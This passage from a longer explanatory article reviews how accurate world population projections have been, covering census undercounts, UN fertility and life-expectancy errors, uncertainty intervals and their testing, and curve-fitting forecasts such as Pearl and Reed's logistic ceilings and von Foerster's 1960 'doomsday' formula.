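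Late and incomplete censuses are a wider problem. WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, reports that by mid-2024, countries with nearly a quarter of the world's people had not published results from the round of censuses due around 2020. According to an estimate it reports, the latest round missed one in three Africans.

New data can even show that a projection once judged too high was actually too low. In 1979 the demographers Shunichi Inoue and Y. C. Yu concluded that the UN had projected too much growth for China. Estimates of China's population then rose sharply, with the 1975 figure going from 839 million to 895 million within five years. Using later data, Keilman found that the UN had projected too little growth. By these figures, China's birth rate after 1975 was on average 1.9 per 1,000 higher than the UN had projected.

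More recently, some countries have registered far fewer births than the UN estimated. Colombia counted 510,000 in one year, while the UN estimated 705,000, according to Fernández-Villaverde in the Washington Examiner. He says the shortfall was 10 to 20 per cent in many places with reliable records.

Registers miss some births, but probably not enough to explain Colombia's gap. In Brazil, registration covers about 94 per cent of births, according to Castanheira and Kohler. If Colombia's coverage were the same, it would have had about 543,000 births, still 23 per cent below the UN's estimate. Out-of-date figures don't explain the whole gap either. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Anticipated demographic collapse scatters development maps* reports that Colombia's births had fallen by 22 per cent in five years. That implies about 650,000 births at the start, still below the UN's figure.

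Old corrections for missed births can cause errors too. Castanheira and Kohler argue that Brazil should stop using one such method in its official fertility rates. Surveys now miss fewer births, and the method gives biased results when women postpone having children.

### Are billions of rural people missing?

Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025) made a much larger claim about starting data in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*. They tested five maps that divide the world into small squares and estimate how many people live in each, comparing them with records of how many people dam builders had resettled from 307 rural areas in 35 countries. The maps showed 53 to 84 per cent fewer people than the records. The paper suggested that incomplete rural censuses were a major cause.

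Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Billions uncounted* that the result, taken literally, would mean 1 to 2.6 billion people were missing from the world total. They give several reasons not to take it literally. Residents may leave long before a dam is finished. The Brombachsee project in Germany took almost 30 years, so a map for ten years before completion could correctly show an empty valley. Some sites also had very few residents. At another German dam, where about 13 people lived, an estimate of 7 would count as an error of nearly half. Finally, 203 of the 307 sites were in China. Without them, one map's error fell from 67 to 12 per cent, while another's rose from 53 to 71 per cent.

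Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, in their reply to the study, argue that the maps put most of the missing people in the wrong place. Such maps start with a census total for a district and distribute it among the squares, using features such as water and buildings. A map that treats a new reservoir as if it had always been there puts the valley's former residents in neighbouring squares, but the district total doesn't change. They estimate that reservoirs cause such misplacement for less than 2 per cent of the world's rural population.

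Most of the differences between the maps disappeared when the mapmakers included the land within five kilometres of each reservoir, according to WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*. This supports the mapmakers' explanation but does not show that the censuses were complete, because the maps rely on the same censuses and would share any undercount.

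The researchers who did the dam study later added a note to Aalto University's *“Significant proportion” of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study*, saying that they did not estimate the world total and that people placed on the wrong part of a map may still have been counted. Censuses do miss people, but the study is not good evidence that billions are missing.

### Mistakes about fertility

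American forecasters in the 1940s had seen very low birth rates during the Depression and expected fertility to stay near or below replacement. The baby boom followed instead, and by 1957 American women were having about 3.7 children each.

Forecasters then missed the baby bust. According to Keilman, the UN's 1968 revision put Europe's birth rate too high by 3 per 1,000. The actual rate in the 1970s was roughly 15, so the UN had expected about 18. The error in Northern America was larger. A UN forecast published in 1973 projected that world fertility would fall from 4.7 children per woman in the late 1960s to 3.3 in the late 1990s. It actually fell from about 4.9 to 2.8.

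Some countries changed even faster. UN projections from the 1950s gave Singapore almost three times as many children under five in 1980 as there actually were, according to Khan's *A Comparative Analysis of the Accuracy of the United Nations’ Population Projections* (2003). More recently, India Weekly reports, Turkey's fertility rate fell to 1.48 children per woman, a level the UN had not expected until around 2100.

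Iran's fertility fell by more than 70 per cent in 30 years, according to research quoted in C-Fam's *Muslim World Faces Devastating Fertility Decline*. Bulatao's figures imply that the UN's 1984 projection for Iran was about 3 million people too low after five years, while its 1994 projection was about 5 million too high for 1995. Five years of unexpectedly low fertility could hardly explain an error of 5 million in a country of some 60 million, so the projection probably also used the wrong figures for starting population or migration.

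South Korea's fertility was already very low in the late 2000s, at about 1.2 children per woman. In 2008 the UN assumed that such low rates would rise by 0.05 every five years. At that pace, South Korea's would have reached about 1.35 by the early 2020s, but it was 0.72 in 2023.

The errors went in both directions. Forecasters missed low fertility in some regions, but they were also surprised by the slow fertility declines in sub-Saharan Africa that Liu and Raftery describe, and these errors could offset each other.

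### Too many children and too few old people

UN projections for Europe and Northern America made between the 1960s and 1990 consistently overestimated the number of young children and underestimated the number of very old people. After 15 years, the error was 12 per cent for both children under five and people aged 80 or over, according to the National Research Council. Projections for people between 15 and 64 were usually within 2 per cent.

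Errors of this kind barely affect the total. If 7 per cent of a population are under five and 3 per cent are 80 or over, the total is only about 0.5 per cent too high. But a government that planned from the projection would have too many nurseries and too few nursing homes.

The forecasts projected too many children because of the baby bust, and too few old people because death rates fell faster than forecasters expected, especially among women. All ten UN forecasts that Keilman checked projected too high a world death rate in every period. The next table shows projections of world life expectancy for 1985–90, which Keilman compares with an actual figure of 63.0 years.

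| Revision | Projected life expectancy | Error, years |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 62.5 | −0.5 |
| 1973 | 60.7 | −2.3 |
| 1978 | 61.0 | −2.0 |
| 1982 | 60.4 | −2.6 |
| 1988 | 61.5 | −1.5 |
| 1990 | 63.9 | +0.9 |

The 1968 revision is the oldest projection in the table and the most accurate, but only because two errors largely offset each other. Its starting figure for life expectancy was almost three years too low, and it then projected a gain of 9.4 years over two decades, when the actual gain was 7.1. Later revisions were less accurate even though they covered shorter periods.

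Forecasters overestimated life expectancy in some regions. In the former Soviet Union, it stayed between 67.5 and 69.5 years from 1970 until the late 1990s, although every projection had assumed it would rise. In sub-Saharan Africa, 20-year projections were almost five years too high, partly because of HIV/AIDS.

### Recent trends and old assumptions

When a birth rate changes suddenly, forecasters have to decide whether the change will last. In the 1940s they wrongly treated low fertility as permanent. In the following decades they made the opposite mistake, expecting low or falling fertility to return to a level they considered normal. Keeping such an assumption after the evidence contradicts it is called assumption drag.

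Poor data can't explain the UN's error for Finland, which has excellent birth records. Finnish fertility fell from 1.86 births per woman in 2010 to 1.36 in 2019. *Whiff after Whiff* (2024), a post on the blog Do the Math by a critic of the UN's figures, shows that the UN's projections in 2010, 2012, 2015 and 2017 all had it recovering. India's official forecasters have made a similar mistake with the state of Kerala, substantially overestimating its population since the 1980s.

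Better methods have probably done little to solve this problem. Keilman (1997), in *The Accuracy of the United Nation's World Population Projections*, cites studies of a few industrialised countries that found only a weak link between more sophisticated methods and greater accuracy. Khan found that UN projections for six Southeast Asian countries had improved because they started from better data, but the forecasts of change from that starting point had not clearly improved.

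Those studies are too old to test the UN's present fertility model. The model should reduce one source of assumption drag, because it re-estimates each country's path from the data in every revision, so an analyst no longer has to decide when to abandon an old target. But it still assumes that low fertility will move towards a long-run level, and the repeated errors for Finland occurred after the UN had adopted it. The average long-run level has since come down from 2.1 to 1.62, so a similar error would probably be smaller. But that change took 14 years, and if fertility settles well below 1.62, the UN will again be projecting recoveries that don't happen.

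## How uncertainty ranges are made and tested

The UN publishes a high and a low variant alongside the medium one. Women in every country have on average half a child more in the high variant than in the medium, and half a child fewer in the low. The UN phases this difference in, starting with a quarter of a child from 2024 to 2028, then 0.4 from 2029 to 2033 and half from 2034. Death rates and migration are the same in all three variants. In the 2024 revision, the high variant reaches 14.4 billion people in 2100 and the low variant roughly 7 billion, according to Population Connection's *UN population scenarios*. In the 2017 revision, the totals were 16.5 and 7.3 billion, according to Population Matters' *16bn or 7.3bn in 2100?* (2017).

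The variants show how sensitive the total is to fertility, but nobody has worked out how likely they are. The half-child difference in fertility they assume is just a round number. It is about two-thirds of South Korea's fertility rate in 2024 and less than a tenth of Niger's, so a change of that size can hardly be equally likely in both countries.

The variants also assume that the projections for all countries will be wrong in the same direction. The world's high total is the sum of every country's high total. To reach it, fertility would have to stay half a child above the medium variant in Nigeria, China, Brazil and every other country at once for the rest of the century. The National Research Council describes a model with such perfect correlations between countries as "empirically known to be false".

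In its 2000 review, the Council compared the variants with its own 95 per cent prediction intervals, ranges that should have a 95 per cent chance of containing the actual population. The table gives the full width of each range as a share of the central projection 50 years ahead.

| | UN low to high variant | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 13 large countries | 31% | 73% |
| Median of 10 regions | 32% | 45% |
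| World | 32% | 22% |

The UN's range is about equally wide at every level, from single countries to the world. The Council's interval narrows as countries are added together, because errors in their projections partly cancel. Varying fertility by the same half a child per woman at every level therefore gives a range that is too narrow for most countries and too wide for the world.

The variants also have an uneven record. The Council compared nine rounds of UN projections with actual populations from 1965 to 1995. The world total fell between the low and high variants about half the time in projections of five or ten years, and almost always in those of 15 years or more. For regions, the range contained the actual population in fewer than 20 per cent of five-year projections and 40 per cent of those for 20 years or more.

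High and low variants can be especially misleading about ratios. In the US Census Bureau's 1992 projections for 2050, the working-age population and the elderly population each varied by about 26 per cent around the middle series, but the ratio between them varied by only 3 per cent. The two groups rose and fell together because of how the Bureau combined its assumptions. A pension planner who relied on that range would have thought the ratio was almost certain.

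### Three ways to attach a probability

One way to make an uncertainty range is to measure how wrong earlier projections were and assume that the next will be about as wrong. The National Research Council did this with the errors in four UN projections made between 1973 and 1994. It simulated 10,000 futures around the UN's 1998 revision, whose medium figure for 2050 was 8.9 billion. The resulting 95 per cent interval was 7.9 to 10.9 billion. The population was smaller in 2050 than in 2030 in only nine of the simulations.

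The results of this method depend heavily on which period the errors come from. For the United States, the Council put the top of the interval 50 years ahead at about 19 per cent above the central projection. An earlier forecast by Ronald Lee and Shripad Tuljapurkar, based on data from the whole twentieth century, had put it at 37 per cent. The decades after 1970 were unusually calm in the United States, and the baby boom came before them.

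Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues at IIASA relied on expert judgement instead. For a forecast published in 1996, they chose high and low values of fertility, mortality and migration for 13 regions, intending each range to cover roughly 90 per cent of possible futures. They drew random paths from these ranges, which gave a 95 per cent interval of 8.1 to 11.9 billion for 2050. In a new forecast published in 2001, Lutz, Warren Sanderson and Sergei Scherbov estimated a chance of about 85 per cent that world population would stop growing this century.

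Expert judgement needs much less data than the other methods. But the National Research Council warns that experts are often overconfident, and it is hard to know what they have in mind when they give a range. A range for fertility in a single year should be wider than a range for average fertility over 50 years, because high and low years partly cancel out. In the United States, the range for the long-run average needs to be only about 60 per cent as wide as the single-year range.

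The UN simulates future populations from its own models of fertility and life expectancy. It released experimental results in November 2012 and official ones on 11 July 2014, according to *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014). It then made the method part of its 2015 revision.

### From simulated countries to a world total

In the 2024 revision, the simulation works like this:

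1. For each country, a computer draws one possible path to 2100 for the total fertility rate, one for life expectancy and one for net migration.
2. It turns these into rates at each age and runs the cohort-component method, which gives one possible future population for the country.
3. It repeats this until every country has 2,000 possible futures.
4. It adds up future number 1 from every country to get the first world total, then future number 2, and so on, which gives 2,000 world totals for each year.
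5. It sorts the totals for a given year. Dropping the lowest 50 and the highest 50 leaves the 95 per cent interval, and dropping 200 at each end leaves the 80 per cent interval.

The same 2,000 paths give the chance of a peak this century. If the world total reaches its maximum before 2100 in 1,600 of them, the probability is 80 per cent.

The result depends on how strongly the countries' errors are related. Take ten countries, each with a projected population of 1 billion and a standard deviation of 0.2 billion, so that the 95 per cent interval for each is about 0.6 to 1.4 billion. If the errors of any two countries have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total, in billions, is

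0.2 × √(10 × (1 + 9ρ))

| Correlation between countries | Standard deviation of the total, billions | 95 per cent interval for the total, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.63 | 8.8 to 11.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 8.3 to 11.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 7.1 to 12.9 |
| 1 (all err together) | 2.00 | 6.1 to 13.9 |

Errors in country projections partly cancel in the world total if they are independent. The high and low variants instead assume a correlation of 1, so nothing cancels and the total is as uncertain, in percentage terms, as each country's projection.

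Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the interval 38 per cent wider than it would be if the errors were independent. The effect is larger with more countries, because independent errors mostly cancel out in the total while shared errors do not. If the same 10 billion people lived in a hundred equal countries, each with the same percentage uncertainty as before, a correlation of 0.1 would make the interval more than three times as wide.

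Correlations this small are very hard to measure. In past UN projections, the National Research Council found an average correlation of 0.15 between countries in the same region, ranging from 0.01 in the Middle East to 0.50 in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. It used 0.375 to be cautious. Adding a correlation of 0.1 between regions widened the world's range by 25 to 30 per cent, but the council could not distinguish 0.1 from zero with the data it had.

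The UN's fertility model produces some correlation between countries because the countries share a world distribution. Raftery and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that this might miss some of the correlation between neighbours. The UN Population Division now adds further correlation between countries that share a border, had the same colonial ruler after 1945 or are in the same region. It adds none for life expectancy, where the model's errors show little correlation between countries.

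### Testing the intervals

An 80 per cent interval is well calibrated if it contains the outcome about 80 per cent of the time. Demographers usually test this by fitting the model to early data only, projecting the later years and counting how often the actual figures fall inside the intervals.

Raftery and colleagues report a test of this kind for 159 countries. The model used data from 1950 to 1990 to project populations up to 2010, and they describe its intervals as reasonably well calibrated. Two later tests covered shorter periods:

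| What the test projected | Data used | Years checked | Inside 80% interval | Inside 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility in 201 countries, UN method of the time | up to 2005 | 2005–15 | 74.0% | 86.7% |
| The same, allowing for errors in past fertility data | up to 2005 | 2005–15 | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Total population in countries with widespread HIV | 1970–2010 | 2010–15 | 97% | 100% |

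Liu and Raftery tested the UN's method of projecting fertility on two five-year periods in each country, or 402 values in all. About 53 values fell outside the method's 95 per cent intervals, when about 20 should have. Once the model treated past fertility data as uncertain, the number dropped to about 22. This is good evidence for the change, which the UN adopted in 2022. But Liu and Raftery produced no projection for China, where families had hidden births from officials enforcing the one-child policy. China later became one of the main reasons the UN lowered its projections.

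*Probabilistic Population Projections for Countries with Generalized HIV/AIDS Epidemics* (2016) tested 80 per cent intervals for countries with such epidemics. Only Eswatini, then called Swaziland, fell outside its interval. Well-calibrated intervals would have missed about one country in five, so these were probably too wide.

Tests on individual countries can't show whether the interval for the world is right. In the ten-country example, every country's interval could be perfectly calibrated whether the correct range for the total was 8.8 to 11.2 billion or 6.1 to 13.9 billion. These tests are also somewhat easier than real forecasting, because the models' designers already knew roughly what had happened in the later years.

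Checking a published interval against the later population is a fairer test, but few intervals have reached their target year. The National Research Council gave a 95 per cent interval of 6.58 to 7.01 billion for 2010. The UN's 2024 revision puts that year's population at 7.02 billion, just above the interval. Much of this small miss comes from the starting data. The UN has since raised its estimate for 2000 by 1.8 per cent, whereas the Council had allowed for a starting error of only about 0.7 per cent.

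In 2017 the United Nations gave 95 per cent intervals of 8.4 to 8.7 billion for world population in 2030 and 9.4 to 10.2 billion for 2050. Its latest medium projections fall within both intervals. Population Matters' *Reproductive rights and the UN's 2024 population projections* (2024) gives the 2030 projection as 8.5 billion, and the 2050 projection is 9.7 billion. It will soon be possible to test the 2030 interval against the actual population.

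The two methods give intervals of different widths for the world total. For a projection 35 years ahead, the National Research Council's interval is 18 per cent wide from bottom to top, and the UN's 2017 interval is 8 per cent wide. The UN's past errors support a width closer to the UN's figure. Its projections of the world total made 29 to 45 years ahead, from the 1957 revision onwards, had an average error of 1.9 per cent. If errors follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of them should be within 4.7 per cent in either direction, which gives an interval about 9.4 per cent wide.

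Over shorter periods the UN's intervals look too narrow. The interval for 2030 allowed for an error of less than 2 per cent after 15 years. The 1998 and 2002 revisions were about 5 per cent too low for 2025, a larger error than even the UN's later interval for 2050 allowed for.

### From a 30 to an 80 per cent chance of a peak

The United Nations' 2017 revision gave a 95 per cent interval of 9.6 to 13.2 billion for world population in 2100, around a central figure of 11.2 billion. (Liu and Raftery give the lower limit as 9.5 billion.) By 2022 the interval was 8.9 to 12.4 billion and the central figure was 10.4 billion. The 2024 summary shows the new interval on a chart without stating its limits. The lower limit is probably still close to 9 billion, since the central figure has fallen only slightly, to 10.2 billion.

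IIASA's central projection of about 10 billion is well inside that interval. IHME's 8.8 billion is so close to the lower limit that it could be on either side. Earth4All's central projection of about 7 billion is well below the limit. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's projection is almost certainly below it too, because their population peaks at 9.0 billion in 2056 and then falls for more than forty years. Both projections are also below 9.4 billion in 2050, the lower limit that the UN gave for that year in 2017. The UN's interval measures uncertainty within its own model, and these groups start from different assumptions.

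The estimated probability that world population will peak this century has changed much more than the intervals have. The UN put it at about 30 per cent in 2014, 27 per cent in 2017, about 50 per cent in 2022 and 80 per cent in 2024. The 2024 figure is close to the one Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov gave in 2001.

The UN Population Division cites low fertility in China and faster-than-expected fertility declines in Kenya, Niger, Nigeria, Uganda and Zambia. Fertility fell more slowly than expected in Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Yemen, which offset part of the effect.

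The probability of a peak before 2100 could rise this much, even though the central projection for that year fell by only 6 per cent over the decade, because the projected population is nearly level at the end of the century. Whether a simulated path peaks before 2100 depends mostly on whether growth by then is slightly above or below zero. If the simulated growth rates follow a bell curve, a 30 per cent chance of decline puts average growth about half a standard deviation above zero, and an 80 per cent chance puts it about 0.8 standard deviations below. If the standard deviation were 0.15 percentage points, average growth would only have to fall from +0.08 to −0.13 per cent a year to raise the chance of decline from 30 to 80 per cent.

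Such a jump is some evidence that the UN's earlier intervals were too narrow, but a single case can't settle it. Suppose a forecaster gives ten separate events a 30 per cent chance each, so that three should happen. If the forecaster later raises four of them to 80 per cent, about 3.2 of those four should happen, which is more than the three expected from all ten. A well-calibrated forecaster can raise a 30 per cent forecast to 80 per cent at most three times in eight. Such a rise should be rarer still within ten years, with three-quarters of the century still to come.

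### What the intervals leave out

The UN's simulations start from a single estimate of the present population, which leaves out any uncertainty about that number. The UN Population Division says they also leave out uncertainty about past death rates and migration. In 2017 the UN estimated that year's population at 7.55 billion, but the 2024 revision puts it at about 7.65 billion. That correction of 100 million is two-thirds of the margin of about 150 million on either side of the midpoint in the 2017 interval for 2030.

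The ranges also leave out events without precedent in the data. The National Research Council notes that forecasters generally assume "business as usual" and exclude catastrophes such as a global nuclear war or a collision with a large comet. This is reasonable for most users, since plans for schools and pensions would be of little use after such an event. Leaving out a lasting change in how many children people want is less reasonable, because that could happen without a catastrophe.

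The most serious omission is probably the chance that the model itself has the wrong form. The UN assumes in all its simulated paths that low fertility drifts towards a long-run level. If fertility settles well below that level, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect, the simulations will be too high for many countries at once. Correlations based on borders and colonial history would not fully allow for an error shared by countries on different continents.

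Very small probabilities depend most on the model being right. The UN Population Division gives a probability of 0.1 per cent that fertility will return to 2.1 within 30 years in 24 countries with very low fertility and shrinking populations. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is wrong in some important way, and that the chance of recovery would then be 5 per cent. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5, or about 0.6 per cent, which is six times the UN's figure.

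Allowing for other models can also make a conclusion more certain. The other groups' central projections all show the population peaking before 2100. If the UN's model gets three-quarters of the weight, and models in which a peak is 95 per cent likely get the rest, the chance of a peak this century rises from 80 to about 84 per cent. The same weighting would widen the range for the 2100 total, mostly at the lower end.

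## Curves fitted to the total population

Every projection described so far needs assumptions about births and deaths, or at least about fertility. A much simpler method is to fit a formula to past population totals and extend it into the future. This requires no data on births, deaths or ages, so the forecast depends heavily on which formula the forecaster chooses.

The three most common formulas differ in what happens to the percentage growth rate as the population, N, gets larger:

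| Curve | Growth rate | Population at time t |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | r | N(0) × e^(rt) |
| Logistic | r × (1 − N/K) | K / (1 + A × e^(−rt)) |
| Hyperbolic | c × N | 1 / (c × (t₀ − t)) |

In exponential growth the rate never changes, so every doubling takes the same time. In logistic growth the rate starts near r and falls steadily toward zero as the population approaches a ceiling, K. The rate is r/2 when the population is half of K. The constant A depends only on the starting size.

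In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 40 years, the next takes 20, then 10, then 5. Even an endless series of doublings would take only 80 years, so the formula gives an infinite population at a definite date, t₀.

*Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* (Lehman, Loberg and colleagues, 2021) treats the three curves fitted to population as versions of one equation, in which the growth rate per person is r + s × N. Here N is the population, and r and s are constants. Growth is exponential if s is zero, logistic if s is negative and faster than exponential if s is positive. A forecaster who extends any of these curves assumes that s will stay the same.

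### Pearl and Reed's ceilings

The Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst introduced the logistic curve in 1838. He estimated that Belgium's population would level off at 6.6 million, then tried a slightly different formula that fit past data equally well but gave a limit of 9.4 million. Belgium had about 11 million people by 2015, according to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?* (2015).

Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University rediscovered the curve in 1920 without knowing of Verhulst's work. They reasoned that growth in a limited area should depend on the number of people already there and on how much unused capacity remained to support more. They fitted this formula to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910:

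population in millions = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 × e^(−0.0313x))

where x is the number of years since 1780. The ceiling was therefore about 197 million.

The forecasts were accurate at first. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, reported errors of 1.6 per cent for 1920, 0.25 per cent for 1930 and 3.7 per cent for 1940. Because the last error was larger, they fitted a new curve to all the data up to 1940, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million. The table compares both curves with the census counts in *U.S. Population Data*.

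| Year | Census, millions | Curve fitted to 1790–1910 | Curve fitted to 1790–1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | 143.8 |
| 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 | 153.0 |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 | 160.4 |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | 174.3 |

The population passed the new ceiling in about 1962 and the old one in about 1967. The second curve used thirty more years of data but was less accurate at every later date in the table, because it was fitted as if the slow growth of the 1930s were part of the approach to a ceiling. The baby boom then raised the growth rate. Immigration also added to the population, and neither curve could account for changes in immigration.

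The world's population passed Pearl's limits sooner. Nautilus reports that he put the limit at 2 billion, which the population had passed by 1930. In the 1930s, when there were about 2.1 billion people, he fitted another curve that levelled off at 2.6 billion some 160 years later, according to Time's *Science*. The population passed 2.6 billion in the early 1950s. Pearl expected contraception and later marriage to slow growth, and they eventually did, but at a much larger population. Lehman and colleagues point out that he assumed world growth was already slowing when its percentage rate was still rising.

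In a passage of their 1920 paper, reprinted by Shulman (1997) in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, Pearl and Reed wrote that fitting a curve cannot by itself demonstrate the law behind population growth. They added that a population would stay on its curve only if the conditions under which it had grown did not change seriously. This caution was sensible, but it made the theory hard to refute, since they could attribute any failure to a change in conditions.

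### The doomsday formula

In November 1960, *Science* published a paper by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois, titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a nearly hyperbolic curve to them. In billions, it is

N = 179 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical error was about 7 per cent, which is small for a formula with three constants that covers nearly two thousand years. The formula gives an infinite population when t reaches 2026.87, in mid-November 2026.

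One of the paper's other constants, which links the growth rate to the size of the population, is wrong. The paper gives it as 5.5 × 10⁻¹², which *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) repeats, but the fitted formula implies about 4.3 × 10⁻¹². The printed value is 0.99 divided by 179 billion, a calculation that is correct only if the exponent is exactly one. The error does not affect the curve.

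The next table compares the curve with the UN's 2024 estimates. The growth rates are yearly averages since the previous row.

| Mid-year | Curve, billions | Actual, billions | Curve's growth rate | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | | |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.23 | 12.4% | 1.2% |

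The curve was too low by 7 per cent in 1960, 10 per cent in 1980 and 4 per cent in 1990. It was 14 per cent too high by 2000 and 16 times too high by 2025. The UN's 1957 projection and a constant growth rate from 1960 were both much closer for 2000.

In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) instead dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s. Both dates make sense because actual growth fell below the curve's rate in the 1970s, but the population was by then about 10 per cent above the curve and stayed above it until about 1993. The curve was almost exactly right that year only because it had first grown too slowly and then too fast.

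This made the formula look better than it was. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a letter in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in Umpleby, *Papers on World Population*). The title was correct, because world population reached 5 billion that year (Lawrence Hall of Science, *The History of Human Population Growth*), while the curve gives 4.7 billion. But the curve required growth of 2.5 per cent a year by then, and the actual rate was well below 2 per cent.

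The growth rate had fallen because women were having fewer children, and the formula has no term for fertility. Its growth rate depends only on the number of people and can't fall while the population is growing, but the actual rate has fallen since the 1960s while the population has kept growing.

### Objections and replies

Some demographers objected straight away that the population could hardly double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes, according to a *Science* article quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). On the curve, the doubling time is about half the time left before the population becomes infinite, so it fell below nine months in May 2025.

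Birth rates set a much earlier limit. Even if nobody died, a population could not grow faster than its birth rate, which for the world was about 35 per 1,000, or 3.5 per cent, in 1960. The curve's growth rate passed 3.5 per cent in 1998. After that, growth along the curve would have required a higher birth rate than in 1960, even with no deaths.

The Princeton demographer Ansley Coale joined the argument with a letter in *Science* in June 1961, and von Foerster, Mora and Amiot replied. Demographers wanted to base forecasts on fertility and mortality. Their opponents thought this left out people's ability to communicate and so enlarge their own resources. They had let growth speed up as the population rose because of this ability.

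In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The forecast did eventually fail, but later than Dorn expected, as world population stayed within about 11 per cent of the curve for more than thirty years.

The authors replied that year in a letter titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". The distinction partly supports them, because their original subtitle said the population would approach infinity only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millennia". But in the paper they also said they could predict doomsday to within about ten years. They argued that this meant extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond their data. The extrapolation is that short when measured in years, but over those years the population on the curve goes from about 3 billion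 to infinity.

### The anniversary

As 13 November 2026 approached, a series of articles about the paper appeared. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the date was a joke, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the science didn't support such precision. The fitted date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, from mid-2021 to mid-2032, so the range has not yet passed. But moving the date of infinite population to mid-2032 and keeping the other constants still gives about 27 billion people in 2025, more than three times the actual number.

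Cohen's more serious criticism was that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This is a fair criticism of the formula but less fair of the paper, which ended by calling for some form of birth control. The paper said the birth rate would have to fall by about half, to just over two children per family, to hold the population steady. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), but the population is still growing, mainly because of momentum and longer lives.

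The economist Javier Birchenall wrote in *Science* that the formula's failure was a cautionary tale about extrapolating from exceptional circumstances. Luis Rocha replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that Birchenall had missed the joke. Rocha knew von Foerster well and had discussed the original paper with him. He says it was a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to act on population growth before natural limits curbed it.

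The text gives Rocha some support. The authors extended their curve backwards and calculated that the first human lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The evidence in von Foerster's archived papers is more mixed. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found that *Science* had sent von Foerster a letter mocking the debate. He took it for a real attack and wrote a withering rebuttal, which he had to rewrite when the journal told him the letter was a joke. MacEachern does not think the archive settles what he intended. Most likely, the date was a joke but the worry about population growth was sincere.

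### Why a good fit is not enough

A curve that closely matches the past can still be of little use for predicting the future, because other curves may match the past just as well. The next table shows three invented populations that start at 1 million and initially grow by about 3 per cent a year. One grows exponentially, and the other two grow logistically with different ceilings.

| Years from start | Exponential, millions | Logistic, ceiling 200 million | Logistic, ceiling 100 million |
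|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| 200 | 403 | 134 | 80 |
| 300 | 8,100 | 195 | 99 |

After 50 years the three curves differ by less than 4 per cent, which is smaller than the errors in many historical population estimates, so nobody could tell from such data which ceiling was right, or whether there was one. After 300 years, the largest population is 80 times the smallest.

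Forecasters have had the same trouble with hyperbolas. *Hominid evolution* (2010) moved the date at which the curve reaches infinity to about 2040, with a formula of roughly 240 billion divided by the number of years left until then. This gives 3.0 billion for 1960 and 6.0 billion for 2000, both within 3 per cent of the actual figures. The paper described the lack of a clear departure from the curve as "rather alarming", although the growth rate had been falling for more than forty years. For 2025 the formula gives 16 billion, almost twice the actual population.

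Curves that level off or turn down are no more reliable. A logistic-type model in Bradshaw (2026), fitted to world data since growth began to slow in 1962, gives a maximum of 11.7 to 12.4 billion between 2067 and 2076. The same model fitted to data from before 1962 gives a maximum of 2.5 billion. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) fits world totals with a different curve, which peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062.

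The world's population has already exceeded that peak, reaching 8.30 billion in mid-2026. The projected fall was never plausible either. Because the formula is symmetrical, the fall is as steep as the rise before it, and the population would have to shrink by an average of 75 million a year for 32 years. About 63 million people died in 2025, so even allowing for more deaths as the population ages, there could be almost no births in that time.

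The logistic curve has an advantage over the exponential and the hyperbola because it levels off, and growth on a finite planet has to stop eventually. But a forecast also has to predict when growth will stop and at what size. For the United States, the fitted ceiling was 197 million with data to 1910, 184 million with data to 1940 and 443 million with data to 2000.

According to *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth*, Pearl and Reed also suggested that a population might follow a series of logistic curves, moving to a higher ceiling before it reached the previous one. With enough ceilings, such a series could fit almost any history of growth, but nobody could use it to forecast without knowing in advance when the next ceiling would replace the current one.

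## The use of projections against arguments from exponential growth

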